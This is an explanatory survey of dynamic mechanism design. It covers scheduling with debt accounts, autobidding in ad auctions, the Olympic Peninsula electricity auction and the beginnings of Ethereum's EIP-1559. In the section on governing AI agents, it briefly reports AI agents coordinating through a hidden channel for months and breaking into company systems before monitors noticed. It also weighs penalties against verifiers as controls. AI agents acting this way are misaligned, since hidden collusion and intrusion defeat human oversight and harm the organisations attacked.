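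No scheduler can guarantee everyone the full benchmark. Suppose jobs expire unless they run immediately, and each of ten laboratories has a worthwhile job one period in ten, independently of the others. In 35% of periods nobody has a job, so the server can complete only 65% of the ideal amount. This share falls towards 63% as the number of laboratories grows and each has jobs proportionally less often. If jobs can wait longer, the attainable share rises towards 100%.

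With ten laboratories, each period runs as follows:

1. Each laboratory reports how many of its waiting jobs belong to its own top tenth.
2. The centre estimates how much each report changes the number of top jobs that every other laboratory can expect to complete, and records the change in a separate account for each pair.
3. If a laboratory's reports have harmed another by more than a set limit, the centre treats its report as zero until the debt falls back below the limit.
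4. The centre picks at random among the laboratories that still have a positive report, and the chosen one runs its best job.

The accounts use the same idea as Csóka's payments between pairs of agents. An honest laboratory sometimes has more top jobs than expected and sometimes fewer, so its debts stay near zero and rarely reach the limit. A laboratory that always claims to have urgent work soon exceeds the limit. The centre doesn't need to know what any job is worth, because by definition one job in ten is in a laboratory's top tenth.

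In the second step, the centre estimates how a report affects the queue, an effect that can last a long time. It simulates the future twice with the same random events, once with the actual report and once with a report that an honest laboratory might typically have made. It stops as soon as the two simulated queues become identical. The average computing time per period grows with the square of the number of laboratories but not with the length of the schedule.

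Lin and colleagues prove that an honest laboratory gets the largest fraction of its ideal utility that any scheduler could guarantee to every laboratory, minus a loss that becomes negligible per period over a long schedule, even if all the other laboratories conspire against it. A plain lottery for each period does much worse. With 200 laboratories and a 10% chance that a waiting job expires, a laboratory that has a worthwhile job in one period out of 200 would complete at most 5% of such jobs under the lottery, compared with at least 63% under the best guarantee.

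The theorem protects honest laboratories but, unlike VCG's guarantee, doesn't show that honesty is always the best strategy. The mechanism isn't efficient in the usual sense, because it gives one laboratory's top tenth of jobs the same weight as another's, even if the first is working on a vaccine and the second on a class project. It also assumes that each laboratory's demand follows the same pattern throughout. A laboratory whose important work piles up before a deadline would report more top jobs than the model predicts, run up debts, and could lose access just when it needs the server most.

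## Advertising auctions between automated bidders

Customers in the inference auction who must spread a budget over many batches face a problem that online advertisers met years earlier. Each time someone loads a web page or enters a search, an advertising platform auctions the right to show an ad. One campaign may enter millions of these auctions, so the advertiser sets a budget or a target and leaves the bidding to an autobidder, which may belong to the platform or to another company. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that autobidders handle more than 80% of online advertising traffic.

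A client might ask for as many clicks as possible for $500 a day, or as many sales as possible at an average cost of $20 each. The platform predicts how likely each impression (one display of an ad) is to produce a click or a sale. Auction designers therefore often assume that the platform knows the value of each impression. They treat the client's budget and target as its private type, whereas the static model treats the values as private.

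### One multiplier for a million auctions

In the survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) write the autobidder's problem as follows. Let *v*ⱼ be the value of impression *j*, *p*ⱼ its price, and *x*ⱼ equal 1 if the autobidder wins it and 0 if not.

- Maximize the total value won, Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ,
- while spending no more than the budget, Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *B*,
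- and earning the required return on spend, Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ τ × Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

Unlike an ordinary bidder, which maximizes value minus payment, this one is a value maximizer, and payments affect its bids only through the constraints. Such a bidder is practical for advertisers because few can say what a click is worth in dollars, but anyone can check whether a campaign stayed within its budget. The survey also reports an argument by Perlroth and Mehta that even an advertiser who cares about profit may prefer to state a target if the platform cannot commit to its reserve prices and can raise them after seeing the bids.

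An autobidder can't influence the price it pays in a second-price auction, so it faces a list of impressions at fixed prices. Its best plan is to buy those with the most value per dollar until it reaches a constraint. This means buying every impression whose value is more than *k* times its price, for some cutoff *k*. Bidding *v*ⱼ/*k* for each impression *j*, where *v*ⱼ is the impression's value, wins exactly those impressions. The autobidder therefore only has to choose one number by which to multiply all its values.

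Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derived the multiplier from linear programming. With values scaled so that the required return is 1, it is

*m* = (1 + α_R) / (α_R + α_B)

where α_R and α_B are the shadow prices of the return and budget constraints, meaning the extra value the client would get if that constraint were a dollar looser. Impressions are indivisible, so the rule is only near-optimal. With two constraints it can lose the value of up to four impressions and overshoot each constraint by as many, which hardly matters in a large campaign. The guarantee holds only if the auction is truthful for ordinary bidders. In a first-price auction, an autobidder would rather bid just above the best rival each time, which takes a different multiplier in each auction.

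The best multiplier is usually not 1, so bidding true values in a second-price auction is no longer best. Suppose three impressions are worth 10 each, the rival bids are 2, 5 and 9, and the budget is 7. Bidding 10 would win all three at a cost of 16, while bidding 6 wins the first two for exactly 7. A return constraint instead pushes bids above true values. Suppose the client requires only that total value be at least total spending, and can buy one impression worth 10 for 4 and another worth 5 for 8. Bidding true values wins only the first. Bidding 1.7 times the values wins both, for a total value of 15 and a total cost of 12. An ordinary bidder would refuse the second impression because it loses 3, but the constraint applies to the totals, and the surplus of 6 on the first impression covers that loss.

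Future prices are unknown, so autobidders adjust the multiplier during the campaign. A rule by Balseiro and Gur lowers it when the payment in an auction is above the average budget per auction and raises it when the payment is below. If values and prices are always drawn from the same distribution, the total shortfall against perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. The system in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) forecasts the cost and value of the rest of the campaign at each possible multiplier. It finds the multiplier that would use up the remaining budget and the one that would just meet the cost target, then bids with the smaller of the two.

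### How spare return can halve welfare

A bidder that is free to use its gains on one item to overpay for another can take the second item from the bidder who values it most. In this example, A and B each require only that their total value cover their total spending.

| Item | Value to A | Value to B | A's bid | B's bid | Winner and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 | A pays 0 |
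| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A pays 1 |

A pays nothing for item 1, so it can pay 1 for item 2, which it values at only 0.01, and its total value of 1.01 still covers its bill. B can't win item 2 because it would have to pay 2 for an item it values at 1. Welfare is therefore 1.01, compared with 2 if each item went to the bidder who valued it most. As A's value for item 2 shrinks, the loss approaches half of the maximum welfare.

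The price of anarchy measures such losses. It is the highest attainable welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, for the set of bidders and values that makes this ratio largest. Studies of autobidding use liquid welfare, which is the sum of the most each client could pay for what it receives. That amount is the smaller of the client's budget and the value of what it receives divided by its required return. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that the price of anarchy of second-price auctions between autobidders is 2, so every equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest attainable liquid welfare.

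The proof is short if clients have only return constraints. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) gives a version that also covers pages with several ad slots.

1. No client pays more in total than the value it receives, so revenue is at most welfare.
2. Consider any item and the client who should have it. If that client wins it, welfare includes its value. If another client wins, the price is at least the first client's bid, which is at least its value, because a client with only a return constraint never gains by bidding less. Revenue then covers the value.
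3. Welfare plus revenue is therefore at least the best attainable welfare. Since revenue is at most welfare, welfare is at least half of the best.

Google's ad exchange moved to first-price auctions in 2019. In first-price auctions, the bound is also 2 when all bidders are value maximizers, and about 2.18 when some maximize profit instead. The auction is fully efficient if every autobidder must use a single multiplier for all its bids and has no budget limit. Each client then pays the same multiple of value for everything it wins, so the return constraint lets it bid its true values but no higher, and the highest value wins.

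This result can fail when clients have budgets. Suppose A has no budget limit and values item 1 at 1.10 and item 2 at 0.10, while B has a budget of 1 and values them at 100 and 1. To win item 2, B needs a multiplier above 0.1, but then it bids more than 10 for item 1 and wins an item it can't pay for. B therefore has to bid so low that it wins nothing, and liquid welfare is 1.20 instead of 2.10. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) shows that with many clients in B's position, the ratio can grow as large as the number of clients.

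Randomization lowers the price of anarchy somewhat. In a truthful auction by Mehta, the second-highest bidder sometimes wins if the top two bids are close, which reduces it to about 1.9 for two bidders. A first-price version by Liaw and colleagues reduces it to 1.8. Nobody has yet found a randomized auction that keeps it below 2 for every fixed number of bidders without using information about their values.

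Platforms usually have such information. In the table's example, a reserve price of 0.90 on item 1 would leave A too little slack to buy item 2. According to the survey, if the platform can estimate each value to within a fraction γ of the truth, reserve prices combined with bonuses added to bids reduce the bound to 2/(1 + γ). If γ is 0.9, meaning that each estimate is at least 90% of the true value, the bound is about 1.05.

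The two-item example also has a good equilibrium, in which B bids 1.50 for item 2, A can't afford to outbid it, and each gets the item it wants. A platform may find it hard to steer autobidders towards such outcomes. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a market has an equilibrium noticeably better than the guaranteed half. Both this result and the bound concern the worst case, and typical markets may do much better.

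### Misreporting to one's own autobidder

The client's report is now a budget or a target, and the autobidder bids as well as it can within that limit. A client who reports a tighter limit than its true one may end up better off, because the other autobidders respond to that limit too, which changes the equilibrium. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, give an example with four impressions and two clients, where client 1 has a budget of 20 and client 2 a budget of 49.

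| | Impression 1 | Impression 2 | Impression 3 | Impression 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to client 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to client 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both clients report honestly, the autobidders can settle at multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. Client 1 wins impressions 1 and 2 for 19.11 and can't afford a third. Client 2 wins the other two for 35 and would need 63 to add impression 2.

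If client 1 instead reports a budget of 10, its autobidder bids full value and client 2's autobidder bids about 0.22 times value. Client 1 wins the first three impressions for 10, and its total value rises from 42.1 to 72.1. Client 2 pays 20 for impression 4 and would need 50 to win impression 3 as well, one more than it has.

This second outcome is also an equilibrium when client 1 reports 20. The lie helps by eliminating the first outcome, provided that neither autobidder bids above its client's values. For client 1 to win only impressions 1 and 2 with a budget of 10, both multipliers would have to be so low that client 2 could also afford impression 2.

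Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that clients can sometimes gain by misreporting budgets or cost targets in both first-price and second-price auctions. The same is true of any truthful auction that treats bidders alike and whose allocation doesn't change when all bids double. Clients have less incentive to misreport when they value the same impressions highly. Reporting honestly is a client's best choice in a first-price auction where each autobidder must use a single multiplier, but the client may then gain by splitting its campaign into several with different limits.

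Their strict standard requires the worst outcome of honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) instead compares the worst outcomes of honesty and lying, or the best outcomes of each. On either comparison, a client in a second-price auction never gains by understating its cost target. The proof covers any number of clients if autobidders can bid differently in each auction, but only two clients if each autobidder uses a single multiplier, and it doesn't cover budgets. The result is also of little use to a client who, like client 1, would lie to rule out an unlucky equilibrium and hopes for a good one afterwards.

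A platform can also design the auction for these bidders from the start. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (Liu, Shen and Wang, 2026) assumes that the platform knows all values but not the clients' budgets or required returns. Clients report both, and the platform solves one optimization problem to find prices at which demand equals supply. Demand can jump when a price crosses a client's limit, so the platform divides tied items between clients. Honest reporting is then best for each client whatever the others report, and revenue is at least half of what a platform that knew every limit could collect.

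The outcome is the same as in a first-price auction with one multiplier per client. Liu and colleagues therefore also give a version without central calculation, in which each autobidder adjusts its bids based only on its own values and whether it won. Over many auctions, revenue and each client's average result approach those of the central calculation.

*Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the platform knows the values, but considers only one item and bidders who maximize profit subject to a required return. A bidder who values the item at 100 and requires a return of 2 can pay at most 50. In a truthful auction without randomization, the outcome depends essentially only on these caps, so the seller can run something very close to Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction on them. This earns at least 1/R of the revenue of the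 best truthful auction, where R is the largest required return. If no bidder requires a return above 2, for example, it earns at least half.

### Whether the multipliers settle down

The welfare bounds apply to equilibria, so they guarantee little in a market that never reaches one. Each autobidder adjusts to prices that the others are changing at the same time. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also solve a large class of fixed-point problems that have no known fast solution. Simple adjustment rules are therefore unlikely to find an equilibrium quickly in every market.

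In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) identified markets in which the usual feedback rules converge. In these markets, clients have budgets and no autobidder bids above value. The main condition is that each client's spending responds more strongly to a percentage change in its own multiplier than to changes in all its rivals' multipliers combined. If this holds for all possible multipliers, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the feedback rules lead to it.

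A client who always wins by a wide margin violates the condition. Suppose the client can afford only 8 per impression but bids 100 against a rival who bids 10. If it cuts its bid to 11, it still pays 10 per impression, and if it cuts its bid to 9, it wins nothing. Its spending therefore depends on the rival's bid, and changes with its own bid only when it crosses the rival's. When many comparable rivals compete for each type of impression, a higher rival bid raises the price of some impressions but makes the client lose others, and the two effects on its spending partly cancel. In a first-price auction the condition holds whenever the client spends anything. The theorem assumes a continuum of impressions, fixed spending targets and a market that doesn't change over time, although Afiouni and Kroer also derive approximate results for finite markets.

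With return constraints, the multipliers may never settle. Paes Leme and colleagues had found markets with three autobidders in which the multipliers cycle forever. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can also be chaotic, so that tiny differences in their starting values grow until prediction becomes impossible. This result assumes second-price auctions, one multiplier per autobidder, known values and no budgets.

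Their simplest example has two autobidders and two items. Each values its favourite item at 2 and the other at 1. If both use the same multiplier *m*, each wins its favourite and pays the other's bid, *m*, which leaves a slack of 2 − *m*. Each then updates its multiplier by the rule

new *m* = *m* × exp(η × (2 − *m*))

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. When η is below 1, the multiplier settles at 2 from nearby starting points. At about 1.1 it can alternate between 1 and 3. From about 1.61 upwards it can be chaotic. This chaos is fragile, because it disappears if the autobidders never bid below value, and it leaves average welfare and revenue unchanged. In another example, with one autobidder facing reserve prices, chaos substantially reduces both.

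Chaos can also arise without large steps. Anagnostides and colleagues let the multipliers change continuously, at a rate equal to the slack. They chose items, values and reserve prices that made the autobidders behave approximately like Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaos. In their simulation, small differences doubled about every five units of time. The evidence that chaos persists despite the small errors in the approximation is partly numerical, and the market is an elaborate construction, so the result doesn't show how common chaos is on real platforms.

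Gaitonde and colleagues proved that when all autobidders with budgets use a certain gradient-based rule, liquid welfare is at least half of the optimum even if the bids never converge. In *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023), Lucier and colleagues extended the guarantee to value maximizers with both budget and ROI constraints. These results concern particular learning rules, so they don't cover markets whose autobidders take steps as large as those in the chaotic examples.

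### Language-model agents with budgets

These theorems depend on what a bidder wants and how it adjusts, so some of them apply to LLM agents too. A client who tells an LLM agent to collect as many survey responses as possible for $1,000 has created a value maximizer, and bidding its true value in a second-price auction would be a bad strategy for that agent. If the client instead tells it to keep the average cost per response below $5, the agent has a reason to use its savings from cheap responses to buy overpriced ones, as A does with item 2. The client may also gain by understating its budget.

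The single multiplier is harder to apply outside advertising. An error of four impressions is trivial in a campaign of a million, but an agent that buys four cloud contracts a year could miss all of them through an error of the same size. The formula also adds up the values of individual items, but a travel agent's hotel booking is worth little without the flight.

Advertising platforms can estimate bidders' values from large numbers of past clicks. A marketplace where LLM agents buy unusual goods for different clients would have no such record, so values would be private again and Liu and colleagues' mechanism would lack the information it needs. The convergence results also require every bidder to follow a known adjustment rule with steady spending targets. An LLM agent may instead change its whole approach after reading one message, which a learning rate cannot describe.

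## Household devices that bid for electricity

A thermostat that buys electricity has private information, like an LLM agent shopping for a client, but it is a much simpler bidder. It needs only the indoor temperature, the temperature the residents want and recent electricity prices. Thermostats in about 30 homes on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State bid this way from April 2006 to March 2007, in an auction that ran every five minutes. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes the experiment, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran for the US Department of Energy.

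Engineers call this approach transactive energy. A market price, rather than a dispatcher's orders, coordinates heaters, batteries and other flexible devices. Each device sends a price and a quantity rather than its full type, and the operator never learns the reasons behind them.

The peninsula depends on a few long transmission lines, and the project tested whether flexible demand could postpone building more. Its target was 200 homes, but it recruited only 112, which were divided into four groups of similar size. One group had a fixed price of 8.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, one had higher prices at set peak hours, and one had the auction price. The fourth was a control group and received a flat $150.

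Although these homes didn't share a power line, the project treated them, along with five municipal water pumps and several generators, as if they were all on one feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to its customers. It limited this virtual feeder to 1,500 kW until 22 September, 500 kW until 8 December and 750 kW until the end of March.

### How a thermostat made its bid

Residents chose a preferred temperature and a setting with a name such as "maximum comfort" or "balanced economy". Software turned these choices into a bid. In a form that covers both heating and cooling, the formula was

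bid = average price + *k* × σ × *g*/*d*

- The average price and σ, the standard deviation, come from the auction prices of the past 24 hours.
- *g* is the number of degrees by which the house is too cold in winter or too warm in summer.
- *d* is the largest gap that the chosen setting allows.
- *k*, which also depends on the setting, determines how far above the average the bid rises as the gap approaches *d*.

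Suppose the average price is $75 per megawatt-hour, σ is $25, and a house is at 65°F when its residents prefer 70°F. Under "balanced economy", *k* is 2 and *d* is 10, so the thermostat bids 75 + 2 × 25 × 5/10 = $100. Under "maximum comfort", *k* is 3 and *d* is 5, and the bid is $150. Under "maximum economy", *k* is 1 and *d* is 10, and the bid is $87.50.

After each auction, the thermostat used the same formula in reverse to calculate the allowed gap at the new price. At $90, the allowed gap in the "balanced economy" house is 3 degrees, so the heating runs until the house reaches 67°F. At $110, the allowed gap is 7 degrees, and the heating stays off.

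The formula contains no dollar value for warmth. If all prices doubled, the bids would double within a day. A bid therefore reflects the house's need relative to recent market conditions, and the operator can't add up the bids to measure welfare as it could with honest VCG reports. The advantage is that residents never had to put a dollar value on warmth, which few people could do. In the final survey, 55% of respondents didn't remember which contract they had.

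### Clearing the market every five minutes

In each round, a central computer ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the supply offers from lowest to highest, then set the price where the demand and supply curves crossed. The feeder offered power up to its limit at slightly more than the regional wholesale price, and generators offered additional power at prices that covered their running and start-up costs. Refrigerators, lights and other devices outside the project's control entered with a bid of $9,999, so the auction always served them first.

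Suppose the feeder's limit is 500 kW and the uncontrolled devices use 460 kW. Three groups of heaters, each needing 20 kW, bid $150, $100 and $87.50. The first two groups use the remaining 40 kW and the third waits, so the price lies between $87.50 and $100. If uncontrolled use falls to 430 kW, all three groups can run and the price returns to the wholesale level, say $50. If demand rises, the price climbs until it is worthwhile to start a generator.

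The flow through the feeder exceeded the limit in only one of more than 100,000 rounds. In that round the uncontrolled devices alone needed more than the total supply, the price went to $9,999, and the feeder carried 520 kW against a limit of 500 kW. No price could have prevented this, because none of the devices still running could respond to price.

However, the generators on the supply side existed only in software, apart from one 30-kW microturbine. Generators provided about 400 kW of the 901 kW that the market supplied at the highest peak under the 500-kW limit. The market also left out any home whose meter had not reported in the past five minutes, and on average only 55 to 80% of the expected meter data arrived, depending on the group.

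### What happened to bills and peaks

Every home kept paying its ordinary electricity bill. The project also gave each home outside the control group a separate account. It deposited an amount based on past consumption each month, deducted the cost of the electricity used at the contract's price, and paid out the balance every quarter. It sometimes adjusted these payments to stay within budget. The savings below come from these accounts, and the other figures come from Chassin and Kiesling (2008), *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control*.

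| Contract | Average price per MWh | Average use per home | Saving relative to control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $81 | 1.79 kW | 2% |
| Set peak hours | $63 | 1.42 kW | 30% |
| Auction price | $49 | 2.10 kW | 27% |
| Control | None | 2.12 kW | – |

Homes in the auction group paid a low average price, which Chassin and Kiesling attribute to the homes shifting their consumption to cheaper times. Shifting can't be the whole explanation, because the wholesale price was usually near $50, and a home that ignored prices would also have paid about that much for most of the year. Hammerstrom and colleagues note that the real-time price should probably have exceeded the fixed price in winter but didn't.

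The researchers estimated the effect on peaks by using the recorded bids to work out which devices would have run at the average price. Peak load was about 5% lower under the 750-kW limit and up to 20% lower under the 500-kW limit. Peak flow through the feeder fell by 19% and almost 30% respectively under the same limits, but those figures include power supplied by generators. The estimates may also be too high, because when the auction left a house cold, its later bids counted as demand for heat that an ordinary thermostat would already have supplied.

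Lynne Kiesling, an economist who helped design the experiment, summarizes it in a 2026 article in Knowledge Problem. She writes that the auction ran across more than a hundred households, that those on the real-time contract saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%, and that the market held a hard physical limit of between 500 and 1,500 kW. PNNL's figures support a weaker version:

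- More than a hundred households took part, but only about 30 of them had the auction contract.
- The 27% is a saving in the project's accounts, and homes with set peak hours saved slightly more.
- The 15 to 17% appears in Chassin and Kiesling's article as a result for the auction group. Hammerstrom and colleagues' estimates of 5% and 20% cover the whole feeder. They found that only the contract with set peak hours produced a consistently measurable change in the total consumption of homes.
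- The project imposed the limit in software, and the 1,500-kW limit never mattered because demand peaked at 649 kW.

The project's engineers were surprised that thermostats with the auction contract moved much of their heating to the early morning, when electricity was cheapest, even though they could not forecast prices. In the period with the tightest limit, this heating used 14.2 kWh per home per day, compared with an estimated 12.2 kWh at a constant price, so the market moved consumption to cheaper hours without reducing it.

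### Why a price can replace a full report

The operator of this auction knew almost nothing about the homes it served. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets are valuable because they work under these conditions. Knowledge of what people need and what they could do without is scattered among them and changes constantly, so no planner could collect it in time. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

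Hurwicz's model of message exchange made this claim precise enough to test. Each participant at first knows only its own preferences and resources. Participants send messages and revise them in response to one another until nobody wants to change theirs, and the final messages determine the outcome. Economists compare mechanisms by the size of their message spaces, roughly how many separate numbers the final messages must contain.

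In a competitive market, these numbers are the prices and each person's trades. Each person checks privately whether the proposed trade is the best they can afford. If everyone agrees, the outcome is efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An alternative that helped one person and hurt nobody would have to cost more in total at the same prices, which is impossible because it would consist of the same goods.

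Two people trading apples for bread need only two numbers, a price and a quantity. A market with *n* people and *L* goods needs *n* × (*L* − 1) numbers, whereas a full report of preferences must rank every possible combination of goods. Mount and Reiter (1974) showed that, in classical economies, no mechanism that always reaches an efficient outcome can have a smaller message space than the competitive market.

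The theorem depends on how one measures size. Without a smoothness condition, a participant could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. Walker's *On the informational size of message spaces* showed that the result holds under some definitions of size, including the one he found most appealing, but fails under others. The classical result also requires convex preferences, meaning that people like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one (see the survey by Segal, 2006).

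Mount and Reiter's result also assumes that participants answer honestly. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, showed that a mechanism generally needs a larger message space if its final messages must also be an equilibrium among self-interested participants.

### Where simple prices fail

Convexity fails when goods are useful only in combination. In the earlier example of two GPU slots, A values only the pair, at 12, and B values one slot at 7, so it is efficient for A to have both. B will want a slot unless each costs at least 7, but then the pair costs at least 14 and A won't buy it. No prices for single slots lead to the efficient outcome, but a separate price of 11.50 for the pair does.

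Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that finds the most valuable division of *L* indivisible items between two agents must reveal a price for each of the 2^*L* − 1 bundles. For 30 items, that is more than a billion prices. The theorem covers all forms of communication, so no sequence of questions can avoid this.

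Accepting less than full efficiency doesn't help much in the worst case. Selling all the items as a single bundle is easy, but guaranteeing more of the possible value than this sale does also takes exponentially long communication. An earlier draft, *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices* (2003), adds that exact efficiency remains exponentially hard even when each extra item is worth less the more items an agent already has. Outside these worst cases, agents with simple preferences may need far fewer messages.

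Some devices also need electricity in bundles, such as a dryer that needs power for many consecutive five-minute periods. Half a cycle may be worth little. The Olympic Peninsula generators had minimum running times, which a price for a single period can't represent. Their software therefore asked a high price to start a generator, then a very low one until its minimum time had passed. This kept the generator running, but the market still couldn't compare plans covering a whole half hour.

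Bidders can also gain by shading their bids, or understating what they would pay. In the example with three groups of heaters, suppose the auction sets the price at the lowest winning bid, $100. The owner of the group that bid $100 could bid $88 instead, still win, and save $12 per megawatt-hour. Setting the price at the highest losing bid, $87.50, removes this opportunity. But if one company owned all three groups, it could withdraw the losing bid and bring the price for the other two down to $50.

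Sellers have the opposite incentive, to ask for more than their costs. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in classical exchange economies no strategy-proof direct mechanism is both efficient and acceptable to every participant, as stated in *Info in networked world* (Schwartz, 2016). The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem gives a similar result for one buyer and one seller even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium. In large markets each trader has little influence on the price, so the gain from shading is usually small. The Olympic Peninsula experiment didn't test this, because the project wrote the bidding software and residents could choose only their temperatures and settings.

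### Prices sent to devices and prices found from bids

Under many electricity tariffs, the utility works out a price from forecasts or the wholesale market and sends it to its customers' devices, with no bidding. Knowledge Problem calls this "prices to devices", as opposed to "prices from devices", which are set by an auction using the devices' bids.

Suppose ten heaters use 5 kW each on a line that can carry 30 kW. Each heater switches off at its own price, somewhere between $70 and $80, and the utility doesn't know these prices. At $65 all ten run and overload the line, while at $85 none run. A utility that reacts only to the last load reading could alternate between these two prices. If the heaters submit bids before the price is set, the utility can find a price at which exactly six run.

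The homes with set peak hours showed a mild form of this problem. Their consumption changed abruptly at the start and end of each peak period because they all received the same signal at once. On autumn weekends, when people got up later than the schedule was designed for, the tariff seems to have delayed the morning peak and made it sharper. But this simpler tariff also reduced total consumption the most, so bidding was not better on every measure.

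Bids give the operator a price that balances one round, but the next round may need a very different price. A house that goes without heat gets colder and bids more later. When the project raised the limit from 500 to 750 kW during a cold week in December, consumption stayed above its estimated normal level for nearly half a day while homes caught up on heating. Some clothes dryers displayed a warning when electricity was expensive, and the price sometimes crossed the warning threshold many times in a short period. Their manufacturer, Whirlpool, suggested that each warning last at least 30 minutes.

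The bidding formula can add to such swings. Because it divides price changes by their recent standard deviation, thermostats become more sensitive to price when prices have been stable. If σ falls from $25 to $5, a rise of $5 lowers the target temperature as much as a rise of $25 did before. Even in classical economies, raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering the prices of plentiful ones doesn't always lead to an equilibrium.

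Later trials produced more modest results. One used a tariff called RTPda, part of which closely resembled the Olympic Peninsula auction, according to IEEE Electrification Magazine (2016). In simulations by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, households on this tariff paid about 4% less than they would have paid on the standard tariff without responding to prices. This figure is more informative than the earlier 27% because it compares the same households. Only 4% of customers overrode their thermostats during two-hour periods of congestion.

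The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) is the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission network. After the original experiment, it was confident the approach could be scaled up but wanted to understand the difficulties better before investing in a large program. It told PNNL that less than several hundred megawatts of flexible demand would be of little use to its whole system. At about 1 kW per home, that means hundreds of thousands of homes, with equipment that somebody has to install and maintain.

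A much larger trial began in 2010. BPA's *A Compilation of Success Stories* reports that the trial coordinated demand across 11 utilities in five states, and the *Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration Project Technology Performance Report* puts its cost at $179 million. Each point in the network forecast its future electricity costs and its energy exchanges with its neighbours. These forecasts, updated every five minutes, took the place of a single auction. White (2015) reported that the technologies could improve efficiency and might reduce costs, but that the project's leaders wanted more research before utilities adopted them nationwide.

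### Feedback as a model for governing AI agents

Kiesling's article in Knowledge Problem proposes this kind of market as a model for governing AI agents. She responds to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a working paper by Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris about agents whose abilities and aims the designer can't fully observe. Their model is static, as they acknowledge. Kiesling sees the same weakness in current practice, where developers evaluate an AI system, deploy it and let it run.

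Kiesling argues that training an AI system to maximize a reward doesn't fill this gap, because nothing in the training process corrects the system if the reward and the intended goal diverge. In the electricity market, by contrast, excess demand raises the price, which reduces demand, and this repeats for as long as the market runs. She adds that the feedback needs an institution with meters, penalties and someone with the authority to change the rules when conditions change.

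The electricity market could correct itself because the project measured the quantity it wanted to limit and programmed the devices to use less when the price rose. Computing power and network capacity suit this approach well, but deception and data theft don't, because no meter records them as they happen. Kiesling wrote after an incident in which AI agents coordinated through a hidden channel for about three months and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The people monitoring them noticed only well afterwards, so no price could have risen in time.

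A reader's comment on the article raises a related objection, that the next price may come too late to prevent some harms. A power line can usually carry a small overload for five minutes, as the virtual feeder did once, and the next price can correct it. But a later price can't undo a leak of private data or the loss of a database. Two software tools that are safe separately might together cause such harm long before the next auction. The commenter would use markets to divide computing power and bandwidth among agents, but would have a separate system check each action before it runs.

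*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that control buildings. A penalty works only if the agent cares about what it would lose, whereas a verifier between the agent and the equipment can block a forbidden command. The Olympic Peninsula project had a simple safeguard of this kind. The water pump operators feared that the market would let their reservoirs run low, so the project let the market delay pumping only while the water was within three feet of full.

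A verifier relies on a model of the building, so the temperature can still leave the permitted range if the model is wrong. Commands that are harmless individually can also use up shared capacity when combined. If a feeder has 10 kW to spare and five agents each request 5 kW, a verifier that approves requests in order of arrival will serve the first two, which gives every agent a reason to request power before it needs it. Ghoroghi concludes that the verifier needs a rule for dividing shared capacity, and that choosing this rule is itself a mechanism design problem.

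## Blockchain fees and rules without a trusted operator

The homes on the Olympic Peninsula could rely on a national laboratory to run their auction honestly, but Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has no such operator. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum's software chooses a participant to add the next block of transactions. This block producer decides what goes into the block and may cheat if it is profitable. Since August 2021, a rule called EIP-1559 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559) has set the price of a place in a block. It is a dynamic mechanism whose price follows demand. Its designers had to assume that the people running it, like its users, are self-interested.

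### How the base fee follows demand

Ethereum measures computing work in gas. A simple transfer of money uses 21,000 gas. Users pay for gas in gwei, billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Before 2021 they bid in a first-price auction. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *EIP 1559* that the lowest successful bid was usually about 2 gwei but had once exceeded 200, although an extra transaction burdened the network equally at both prices. Users had to guess one another's bids and often overpaid.

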